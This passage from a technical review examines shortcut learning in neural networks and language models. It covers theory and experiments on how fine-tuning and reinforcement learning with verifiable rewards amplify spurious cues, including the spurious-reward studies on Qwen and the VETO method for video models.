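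In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tracked how networks learned the cue and the evidence during training. The label depended on the evidence, a function of several binary inputs, while the cue was usually a simpler function of other inputs. Simpler or more reliable cues delayed learning of the evidence, and even a cue nearly as complex as the evidence slowed it. The networks eventually learned the evidence perfectly when given unlimited fresh examples, even with a cue that was right 99% of the time, but when data were limited, the delay led to worse performance. The networks also retained the cue in a separate group of neurons after learning the evidence.

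*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves part of this. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each update from a random batch of examples. In the paper's task, each input is a list of $d$ values of +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether the first two differ (the logical function XOR). Neither value alone helps predict the label. The third value is a cue that predicts the label on all but a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, and the remaining values are noise. The network has two layers and trains on a fresh batch at each step. The proof assumes small initial weights, batches much larger than $d$, and a $\lambda$ that shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows, so that the cue almost never fails.

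Under these assumptions, learning has a fixed order:

1. In a very short opening phase, the signs of the weights align so that every neuron's response to the cue pushes the output in the right direction.
2. The weight on the cue grows exponentially. The weights for XOR can also grow exponentially, but the cue has a head start of a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$.
3. For most of training, the network is already confident on nearly all examples. The cue's growth slows, and the gradient for XOR becomes exponentially small.

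After as much training as such a network would need to learn XOR without a cue, its accuracy is close to 100% on examples where the cue is right and close to 0% on examples where the cue is wrong.

The proof doesn't settle what happens if the cue fails at a constant rate. In simulations with 100 inputs, XOR stayed suppressed when $\lambda$ was 0.1. With more frequent failures, the weight on the cue grew too large, shrank again, and let some neurons pick up XOR after about 500 steps. For an idealised single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar show that once the cue has settled, the XOR weight grows at the rate

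$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the factor $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is 0.18, which matches the smile example, where 100 clips gave a push of 18. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, it overtakes the cue after about 13 units of training time when the cue fails on 10% of examples, 59 units at 1% and 404 units at 0.1%. So the model can still learn to use the evidence from rare exceptions, but slowly. A full proof for whole networks remains open.

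In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) reach a partly contrary result. They find that gradient descent on the whole dataset at once favours the shortcut, while SGD with small batches favours the evidence. Their analysis uses squared error and assumes that separate subnetworks for the two features already exist, so it reveals little about the first phase of learning. The two theories may be compatible, since the XOR proof uses very large batches, in which random variation mostly averages out. In Li, Gai and Zhang's experiments on Colored MNIST, the network learned colour first and digits later, and smaller batches reduced its reliance on colour.

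### Where in the network the shortcut sits

Separate groups of neurons for cue and evidence might let engineers find the shortcut in one place and remove it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested this on four types of image network, most of them fine-tuned from pretrained versions. They divided each network into six blocks and trained two copies in parallel, one on clean images and one on images with a planted cue. The copies shared some blocks, so the researchers could measure how much of the extra error came from the blocks that weren't shared.

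The shortcut depended on more than one block, and the blocks before the last contributed most of the representation of the cue. This happened mostly in the middle blocks for a digit watermarked onto a photograph, and in the second-to-last block for gender in CelebA. When the earlier blocks had learned from clean images, training the last block on images with the cue caused almost none of the extra error for watermarks and backgrounds, and at most 18% of it for gender.

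The last block contributed most to the neglect of the evidence. Training only that block on clean images, on top of earlier blocks trained with the cue, removed 67% to 88% of the extra error. The earlier blocks must therefore have kept much of the evidence, even though the network made little use of it in its answers. Qiu and colleagues found the same in their networks, where retraining only the last layer on balanced data reduced the weight on the cue's neurons. Such retraining requires data in which the cue no longer predicts the answer. Tsoy and Konstantinov also found that the pattern varied with dataset, architecture and optimiser, and they doubt that one layer-by-layer remedy will work everywhere.

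### Do all learning objectives prefer the cue?

The models described so far are discriminative, meaning they learn $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given an input. A generative classifier instead learns $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the whole input given a label, and picks the label that best accounts for the input. A smile might be enough to predict "friendly", but it can't account for the rest of the clip.

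Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared the two approaches on five datasets. They trained all models from scratch and tuned them without information about the cue. In the table, accuracy after a shift is accuracy on the worst-scoring group, on data from a new source, or both.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier: familiar data / after shift | Generative classifier: familiar data / after shift |
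|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird type; background is the cue) | 88.8% / 32.2% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour; gender is the cue) | 92.4% / 50.5% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 (cell images; new hospital) | 95.2% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images; new years, worst region) | 51.1% / 27.5% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments; demographic mentions are the cue) | 90.6% / 53.3% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

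The generative classifier did better after the shift on all five. On CelebA, though, it barely beat a discriminative model trained with balanced classes, which scored 68.9%. Most of the image comparisons also involve different architectures, and the generative model was much larger, although enlarging the discriminative networks did not improve their results.

A better controlled comparison trained the same text model on CivilComments with different objectives. The discriminative version scored 35.7% on the worst group and the generative version 61.4%. A third version, which learned to predict the text and then the label, scored 35.4%. So modelling the text helped only when the model predicted it *from the label*. Measurements of the gradients also fit the starvation account. The gradient from comments that fit the cue quickly vanished in the discriminative model but did not shrink in the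 generative one.

These results are good evidence that the preference for cues depends on the objective, though the controlled comparison covers only one dataset and the generative version lost about 12 percentage points on familiar data. Li, Kumar and Pathak found that when they made the evidence noisy in a simplified setting, the generative method did worse than the discriminative one, with or without a shift. The generative method also takes a lot of computation to use because the model must evaluate the input once for every possible label, which would be hard for open-ended answers.

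SFT on answers alone and RLVR both adjust the probability of an answer given an input, so both are discriminative in this comparison. Judging by the third text model, keeping the prompt in the SFT loss instead of masking it out would probably not remove the preference for the cue by itself.

### When the preference should weaken

A cue has less of an advantage if it is hard to read or the evidence is easy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a linear model with one feature of each kind. If $\alpha$ is the share of examples on which the cue agrees with the label, and $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of cue and evidence in the input, the cue dominates early learning when

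$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c.$$

A cue that is right 90% of the time must be at least 1.25 times as strong as the evidence, and one that is right 75% of the time must be twice as strong. In the paper's simulations, behaviour changed at this boundary, as predicted.

The amount of data also affects which rule a model learns. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, counting both the rule and the corrections it needs. A complex rule gives a shorter total description only if it saves more bits in corrections than it adds in rule length. If a smile indicates the right label 90% of the time, the smile rule needs about 0.47 bits of correction per clip, while a perfect rule based on words and tone needs none. If the perfect rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it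 gives the shorter total after about 21,000 clips. If the smile is right 99% of the time, this takes about 124,000 clips, and if the smile is always right, the smile rule stays shorter however many clips there are. Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks moved between features in the order their theory predicts. More data can also do harm if it makes a complex but unreliable cue worth learning.

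Simplicity bias can also help a model use the right feature, if the evidence is simple and the misleading features are complicated. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that fine-tuned versions of CLIP with a stronger simplicity bias did better on data from outside the training distribution.

### From small networks to language models

Language models also learn simple patterns first. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, collects evidence that their early predictions track how common individual words are, and that they soon form a subnetwork for pairs of adjacent words. It also warns that the underlying preference may be for frequent patterns, which often happen to be simple. This matters for cues because a complicated stereotype could still be very common in text. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding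 Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports theoretical results on simplicity bias in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In its experiments, repeating examples that a small model had been slow to learn lowered the loss on held-out text. This supports the mechanism but does not show that the model relied less on cues.

Fine-tuning differs from these experiments mainly in its starting point. The networks in the XOR proof begin with small random weights, so "simple" there means easy for an untrained network to learn. A pretrained model may already represent sarcasm so well that tone is as easy to use as a smile. It may also already connect smiles with friendliness, which would give the cue a larger advantage. Tsoy and Konstantinov's image networks relied on shortcuts despite pretraining, so good initial features do not reliably prevent the problem.

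Some of these theories fit current training methods better than others. The large-margin result describes cross-entropy training after very many passes through the data, but fine-tuning often stops after a few. Results about which feature a model learns first are more relevant to a short SFT run. The large-margin theorem does not apply to RLVR, but GRPO has its own form of starvation. Once relying on the smile makes every sampled answer to a clip correct, the model learns nothing more about tone from that clip.

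## How associations from pretraining become stronger shortcuts

A pretrained model rarely starts out equally likely to rely on a cue or on the evidence. Before training on any clips, a model that associates smiles with friendliness, as CLIP does, may reason from the smile in half of its outputs and from words and tone in only a tenth. The argument's fourth premise is that this initial difference affects which way of reasoning final-answer training strengthens.

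Reinforcing a route here means making the model more likely to use it. This can happen without any change in the association itself. For example, the model may connect smiles with friendliness as strongly as before but base more of its answers on that connection.

### Two routes with the same reward

Suppose a model can take three routes on a clip. It uses the cue with probability 0.5 and the evidence with probability 0.1, and both lead to the right answer. The remaining 0.4 covers outputs that end in the wrong answer. The model holds a score $z_i$ for each route, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

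$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A plain policy gradient changes the scores in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives the result as a lemma. Each score moves at the rate

$$\dot z_i = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $r_i$ is the route's reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.6, and the moves are

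$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{cue:} &\quad 0.5 \times (1 - 0.6) = +0.20\\
\text{evidence:} &\quad 0.1 \times (1 - 0.6) = +0.04\\
\text{failure:} &\quad 0.4 \times (0 - 0.6) = -0.24
\end{aligned}
$$

The model uses the cue five times as often as the evidence, so the cue's score rises five times as fast. GRPO divides all three score changes by the same standard deviation, which leaves their proportions unchanged.

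The gap keeps widening over many small steps. The same paper tracks training through the quantities $v_i = e^{-z_i}$, which can start here at 1/0.5 = 2 for the cue and 1/0.1 = 10 for the evidence. Because the two routes earn the same reward, training subtracts the same amount from both quantities. The cue route is always $v_{\text{evidence}}/v_{\text{cue}}$ times as likely as the evidence route. This ratio starts at 10/2 = 5 and rises to 9/1 = 9 after training has subtracted 1 from each quantity, and to 8.25/0.25 = 33 after it has subtracted 1.75. By then about 1% of outputs fail, and the evidence route has shrunk from 10% of outputs to 3%, even though every output that used it earned the full reward.

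SFT on answers alone does not sample outputs, but the same analysis applies if the model's computation divides among the same routes. The probability of the right label is then 0.6, and raising its logarithm moves the scores by +0.33, +0.07 and −0.40, which are the moves above divided by 0.6.

Two kinds of training don't widen the gap. A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the output probabilities, where a plain gradient measures it by how much it changes the scores. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) writes the natural-gradient update as

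$$p_i^{\text{new}} \propto p_i\, e^{\eta (r_i - \bar r)},$$

with step size $\eta$. Researchers in online learning know this rule as multiplicative weights, as *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) points out. Routes with equal rewards get multiplied by equal factors, so the cue stays exactly five times as likely as the evidence.

The other exception concerns the penalty that many developers add for drifting away from the base model. The penalty is usually a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training then maximises

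$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \beta \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p_i^{\text{base}}},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives

$$p_i \propto p_i^{\text{base}}\, e^{r_i/\beta}.$$

Again the two successful routes get the same factor and keep the ratio they had in the base model.

| | Cue | Evidence | Failure | Cue : evidence |
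|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 10% | 40% | 5 : 1 |
| Plain gradient, stopped at 1% failures | 96% | 3% | 1% | 33 : 1 |
| Natural gradient, stopped at 1% failures | 82.5% | 16.5% | 1% | 5 : 1 |
| Optimum with KL penalty ($\beta \approx 0.24$) | 82.5% | 16.5% | 1% | 5 : 1 |

Reinforcement learning may amplify or preserve the base model's bias towards the cue, and rewarding both routes equally does not correct it. Even when the ratio between the routes stays the same, the model answers from the cue far more often than before, because both routes become more common as failures become rarer.

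Neither idealisation describes a real run exactly. In a real network the routes share parameters, so strengthening one can also strengthen or weaken the other. Samples are also finite, so if a model uses the evidence route 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight outputs will not include it. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) model GRPO with the multiplicative rule and prove that sampling noise alone can strengthen a model's existing preference. Under purely random rewards, a choice between two options becomes more one-sided on average if the more common option starts below about 82%, and less one-sided if it starts above that.

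The head start matters even when the evidence route earns more reward. In case B, the smile agrees with the label on 90% of clips. If the model has one set of scores for all clips, the cue route earns 0.9 on average and the evidence route still earns 1. The average reward is 0.55, and the plain gradient moves the cue's score by +0.175 and the evidence's by +0.045. The cue's score rises faster, and this reverses only when the average reward comes close to 0.9. A natural gradient increases the ratio of evidence to cue from the first step, but only by about 10% per unit of training.

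### Rewards that carry no information

If training can amplify a model's existing tendencies without help from the reward, it should sometimes do so even when the reward is meaningless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba. They trained it with GRPO under five different rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before training, the model scored 49.4%. All the training questions came from one dataset, but the run that rewarded wrong answers used only questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong.

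| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the base model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit they call code reasoning. The untrained model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and made up the output, since it couldn't run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from questions on which the model switched from prose to code.

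They also changed the habit directly by making Qwen2.5-Math begin every answer with a sentence announcing that it would use Python. This raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. The result is evidence that the habit itself improves Qwen2.5-Math's accuracy, and it shows that the habit helps only models that are good at it.

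Random rewards nearly always failed outside the Qwen family. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 improved little or got worse. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to what each family learned in pretraining.

A random reward should have no net effect, because it pushes each output's probability up as often as down. The proposed exception is clipping, which limits how far GRPO can move the model on one batch of samples. Typically, once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than 20% since the model produced the batch, clipping cancels any push that would move it further but allows pushes back towards the starting value. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work through two cases in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. For a token that starts at a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the remaining pushes are symmetrical. For a token that starts at 0.85,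 the upper limit would be 1.02, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit applies. The net push is therefore upward, and already likely tokens become even more likely.

When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, which rose in some runs and fell in others by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards*, but the 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation.

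Training does not always amplify a strong habit, and in one of the experiments it weakened one. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose counterpart, wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, although it was right 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without. Training on correct answers made it write less code, and almost all of its improvement came from questions where it stopped using code. A strong habit can therefore weaken if the alternative gets clearly more reward, but when a stereotyped cue agrees with the label on nearly every clip, the alternative gets hardly any more.

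OLMo2-7B-SFT included code in 98.0% of its answers, which was similarly unhelpful. Its score fell when training rewarded any boxed answer, but rose by 8.9 points when the answer also had to avoid Python. The second reward ruled out Python directly, which a check of the final answer doesn't do.

### The dispute over contamination

Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards mostly helped Qwen recall test questions from its pretraining data. They gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly.

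They then generated fresh arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, rewarding accuracy steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. The results aren't perfectly comparable with those on MATH-500, because the accuracy reward on the new problems gave partial credit for near misses, while the one on MATH-500 was all-or-nothing.

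Part of the improvement may reflect ability the model already had rather than learning. Wu and colleagues found that, before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better without the official chat template, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to that level. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team behind the original experiment, reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the same model's performance by 19.4% with no training.

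Chen and colleagues reject both clipping and contamination as explanations. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose when clipping was off and sometimes fell when it was on. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before the run without clipping became unstable. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve similarly, although it may be contaminated too.

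Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards harm strong models less because, when most sampled answers are already correct, the rewards misdirect less of the credit that correct answers should get. But in their theoretical model, the average push towards correct answers is still zero, so the argument accounts better for why a strong model suffers less than for why it improves. The Llama result doesn't rule out contamination either, since they say that both the base model and the teacher of that Llama variant show contamination on MATH-500.

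Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, examined the internals of a Qwen model trained with spurious rewards. During training, memorised answers became more predictable to the model, while the text of the questions became less so. Llama and OLMo did not show this pattern. They traced the recall of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. Scaling the activity of particular neurons there increased or reduced the model's reliance on memorised answers. Accuracy also rose slightly on the uncontaminated LiveMathBench, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model was learning the expected format or using abilities it already had.

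*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of RLVR with unreliable rewards, calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. The random rewards may have brought out a coding habit, memorised answers or a general tendency to be right. In each case, they cannot have taught the model which answers were correct, and this is what matters for stereotyped shortcuts. Recalling a memorised answer is also a shortcut, because the wording of a familiar problem serves as the cue. There is some evidence that Qwen does more than recall answers, since Shao and colleagues found that it stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in common benchmark questions.

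### Models with known pretraining data

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what text Qwen was pretrained on. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters. The pretraining text included worked solutions to maths problems from up to three sources, each with a recognisable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are in two different styles of code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in prose. The researchers then applied RLVR and counted how often the models used each format.

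In every mixture tested, one format took over and the others nearly disappeared. In a typical run, this happened during the first pass through the training questions, which was also when accuracy rose most. The chance of at least one right answer among 64 samples fell slightly by the end, which suggests the model had lost some useful alternatives.

The format that was most common at the start did not always become dominant. In one 150-million-parameter model, 62% of the initial solutions were in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but TinyGSM became dominant because it was more accurate. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the formats began in similar proportions and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1 became dominant and final accuracy was lower. In a 1-billion-parameter model, prose became dominant although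 at the start it was the rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM.

The toy model with three routes explains some of this. A common format makes up much of the average reward, so its own reward is often close to that average and its score changes little. A rarer format with clearly higher accuracy can then overtake it. But the toy model can't explain the prose result because its rewards are fixed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to learn to answer correctly in prose, so starting accuracy was a poor guide to how useful the format would become. Starting accuracy could also be a poor guide to how useful evidence will become if a model reads it badly at first.

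Strengthening the KL penalty had roughly the effect the formula predicts. With a penalty ten times as large, the model still wrote mostly in the TinyGSM format but kept some solutions in prose, and its final accuracy was about the same. GRPO also converged on one format, though less stably than PPO, the related algorithm used in the main experiments. Expert iteration, which samples solutions and fine-tunes the original model on the correct ones, changed the mix of formats only slightly, perhaps because every round restarted from the original model.

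The study shows that training on final answers can reduce a mixture of pretrained habits to a single habit, sometimes a less accurate one. However, it uses small models and examines solution formats, which are not cues. It also does not measure whether the model stopped using evidence in the question.

### Social stereotypes

The standard test for stereotypes about social groups is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA. A typical question describes two people from different groups and asks which of them did something that a stereotype attributes to one of the groups. The ambiguous version doesn't include enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". The other version includes enough evidence to answer, and that evidence sometimes contradicts the stereotype.

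*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports evidence against amplification. Its fine-tuned model got 97% of both the ambiguous and the unambiguous questions right. When it gave an answer other than "unknown", it chose the anti-stereotyped option 57% of the time, compared with 37% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 18% for o1. But the model was fine-tuned for rational and moral preferences, so the result doesn't show what happens when a stereotype helps a model predict its training labels. The comparison with o1 also doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the models differ in other ways.

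Other work examines whether written reasoning reduces or worsens stereotyping. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) found a strong correlation on BBQ between flawed reasoning and biased answers. Stereotypes may have caused the flawed reasoning, or difficult questions may have caused both, and we can't tell from the correlation what training contributed. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) tries to reduce stereotyping by fine-tuning ordinary models on the output of reasoning models, so the training target is a worked solution instead of a bare answer. However, its evaluation focuses on final answers, so a model that guesses from the stereotype is still marked correct whenever the text agrees with the stereotype.

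*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) comes closer to a before-and-after design by comparing reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. It uses about 3,460 prompts that ask for agreement or disagreement with a stereotyped statement, so it tests whether a model endorses stereotypes rather than whether it uses them to answer other questions. A model may reject the statement that members of some group are dishonest and still rely on group membership when it has to say who stole the money.

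The reward can also reflect stereotypes. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested reward models trained on human preferences and found stereotypes similar to those in language models, though not consistently across reward models. If a reward model scores the stereotyped answer higher, the cue route gets more reward than the evidence route, and even a natural gradient will strengthen the cue route. The automatic checks in RLVR avoid this problem unless the people who wrote the reference answers relied on the stereotype.

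*SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on emotional and visual cues. Its 532 questions are based on video of *Detroit: Become Human*, a game with branching storylines, and most of the correct answers come from the game's own records of events. Some wrong options are deliberate traps, such as an answer that fits what is most visible on screen but not what happened in the story. The eight models tested did fairly well at recognising intentions and worse at reasoning about causes and alternatives, and they often chose the visual traps. All eight had finished training, so the errors could come from pretraining, later training or both.

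These comparisons show that models have stereotyped associations and sometimes answer from them. None of them isolates the effect of final-answer training on a social stereotype, so the claim that this training makes the problem worse still depends on the derivation above and on experiments with mathematics.

A direct test would train copies of one base model on different sets of clips. Smiles would usually go with the label "friendly" in the first set and, equally reliably, with "unfriendly" in the second. In a third set, smiles would be independent of the label, the kind of control that *Of Chains and Gains* used for image quality. If pretrained associations make a cue easier to learn, models trained on the first set should learn their cue from fewer clips than models trained on the second, and should rely on it more when a test reverses it. If both groups learned equally fast, the smile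 would still be a shortcut, but the stereotype would have made no difference.

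## Shortcuts learned in supervised fine-tuning

Before today's large language models existed, researchers had found shortcuts in models trained on labeled data. One example comes from natural-language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models treat shared words as a sign of implication. This shortcut can give the wrong answer, since "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctors", although both sentences use the same words.

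They trained four models on MNLI, a standard dataset of about 393,000 labelled sentence pairs. Among the pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, 2,158 supported the overlap rule and 261 contradicted it. The rule was right 89% of the time, about as often as the smile in case B. About half of the exceptions had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with another simple rule, without comparing meanings.

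Their test set, HANS, has complete overlap in all 30,000 pairs, but the premise implies the hypothesis in only half of them. The four models almost always answered that it did. On the other half, most of their scores were below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. BERT, the only model with extensive pretraining, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, like the one about the doctors. People did about equally well on both halves, so the other half wasn't simply harder.

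The test alone can't show whether the models failed because of their training data or their design. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, the models generally did very well, which suggests that the data was the cause. When they left some sentence types out of the added pairs, BERT handled several of the missing types but got others entirely wrong. It rejected every valid implication from a passive premise, perhaps because it had learned a new shortcut from the added data and answered "no" whenever the premise was passive.

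In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) instead changed the source of the test data. They took an image network pretrained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned it on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

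The cue for pneumonia was the hospital that an X-ray came from. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from NIH, so ranking the images by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. A network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of these images.

Patients and equipment also differ between hospitals, which could explain the drop. To separate these causes, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and NIH. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the model did about as well on the Indiana data as on its own test data. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, it did better on its own test data but not on the Indiana data. However, the Indiana data included only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, and models trained at a single hospital showed no clear drop there.

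### A video model before and after fine-tuning

Neither study measured how much a model relied on the cue before fine-tuning. Shin and colleagues did measure this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes video and text. They fine-tuned it on Something-Something v2 (SSv2), which contains short clips of simple actions. For each question, the model chooses among three or four descriptions of a clip, most of which differ only in what happens over time, such as whether somebody moves an object left or right. In principle, the model can identify the right description only from the video.

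The wording of a question can reveal the answer, so the researchers applied a "blind filter": they gave the base model each question three times without the video, shuffling the options each time, and removed the question if the model was right every time. This removed 10.4% of the training questions and a similar share of the test questions. The base model then scored 19.3% on the remaining test questions without the video, below the 25.7% expected from guessing.

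Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy with the video from 49.1% to 89.6%, and its accuracy without the video from 19.3% to 49.8%. The gap between the two grew from about 30 to 40 points, so the model also gained more from the video. The SSv2 results alone are consistent with Bayesian reasoning, which combines a prior with evidence.

The result was different on Perception Test, a benchmark with other videos and freely written questions. Fine-tuning left accuracy with the video at 61.1% but raised accuracy without it from 21.3% to 38.3%, so the gap shrank from 40 to 23 points.

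That 17-point rise overstates how much of the shortcut carried over. Perception Test questions have three options, so guessing gives about 33%. The base model scored below that because the filter had removed questions it could answer without the video. Another model could gain about 12 of the 17 points just by guessing differently from the base model. On SSv2, the same effect explains only about 6 of the 30 points. The effect can't explain why accuracy *with* the video didn't improve, since the filter, if anything, puts the base model at a disadvantage there too.

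Testing a model without the video shows what it can do with the text alone, but not whether it relies on the text when the video is present. Shin and colleagues left the video in place and blocked the connections through which the text part of the model reads it. On SSv2, 51% of the fine-tuned model's correct answers stayed correct, compared with 30% of the base model's. On Perception Test, the figures were 46% and 25%. Both the video and the text may have supported some of these answers, so the percentages don't measure how often the shortcut decided the answer.

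The shortcut appeared under every training condition they tried:

- **Training time:** accuracy without the video was far above chance after the first epoch (one pass through the data), so stopping early would not have prevented it.
- **Amount of data:** the shortcut was already substantial with 1,000 questions and grew as the training set increased to 57,000.
- **Base model:** in seven models with up to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning raised accuracy without the video by at least 20 points.

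The researchers did not identify the cue. Reshuffling the options during training made almost no difference, so the cue wasn't their position. The design of the questions may explain part of the rise. Half of the 16 groups of actions contain only two descriptions, so the researchers added two options that are never correct to the questions from those groups. A model that learned only to rule these out, and otherwise guessed, would score about 36% without the video. The rest of the rise must come from something else, perhaps from some actions being more common with certain objects. Fine-tuning on NExT-QA and STAR, two datasets with freely written questions, raised accuracy without the video by smaller amounts, 8.1 and 11.6 points.

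The blind filter also limits the study's evidence about stereotyped shortcuts, because it removes many questions on which an association from pretraining already leads to the right answer. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that SFT creates new shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it strengthens old ones.

### Keeping the update away from the text

Shin and colleagues' remedy, VETO, restricts which parts of the model's internal signals fine-tuning can respond to. They fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction $BA$, so the layer uses $W + BA$.

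Before training, they run 400 questions through the base model without videos or labels and record the activations that enter each layer. They then find the directions $U$ that contain 95% of the energy (the summed squares) of these activations. This takes about 250 of 3,584 dimensions on average. After every training step, they remove those directions from the correction:

$$A \leftarrow A\,(I - UU^\top).$$

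For any activation $u$ within these directions, $Au = 0$, so the layer's output is still $Wu$, as in the base model. The correction can act only on the part of an activation that lies outside them. When the video is present, it shifts the activations at the text positions and raises the share of their energy outside these directions from 5% to about 12%, so fine-tuning can learn from the video.

The table compares this method with ordinary SFT. "Text-only rise" is the increase in accuracy without the video, in percentage points over the base model.

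| Test set | Base accuracy | SFT: accuracy / text-only rise | VETO: accuracy / text-only rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSv2 (training distribution) | 49.1% | 89.6% / 30.5 | 89.2% / 6.0 |
| Perception Test | 61.1% | 61.1% / 17.0 | 64.3% / 4.9 |
| Vinoground | 55.9% | 63.5% / 13.5 | 66.9% / 7.7 |
| AoTBench | 41.3% | 53.1% / 10.9 | 55.2% / 5.6 |
| MVBench | 58.0% | 56.5% / 7.8 | 58.0% / 3.5 |
| TVBench | 42.4% | 44.3% / 7.6 | 46.4% / 3.0 |
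| TempCompass | 64.0% | 65.8% / 4.0 | 67.6% / 2.4 |

On SSv2, the model kept nearly all of its improvement without the shortcut, so the shortcut was not needed for high accuracy. Removing the same number of random directions left the text-only rise at 30.4 points, so the choice of directions matters. Applying the projection only once, after training, suppressed the shortcut but reduced accuracy to 82.4%.

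VETO's advantage over SFT was smaller on unfamiliar benchmarks. It beat SFT on all six, but by only 1.5 to 3.4 points. Ordinary SFT also beat the base model on four of the six, so its lack of progress on Perception Test isn't typical.

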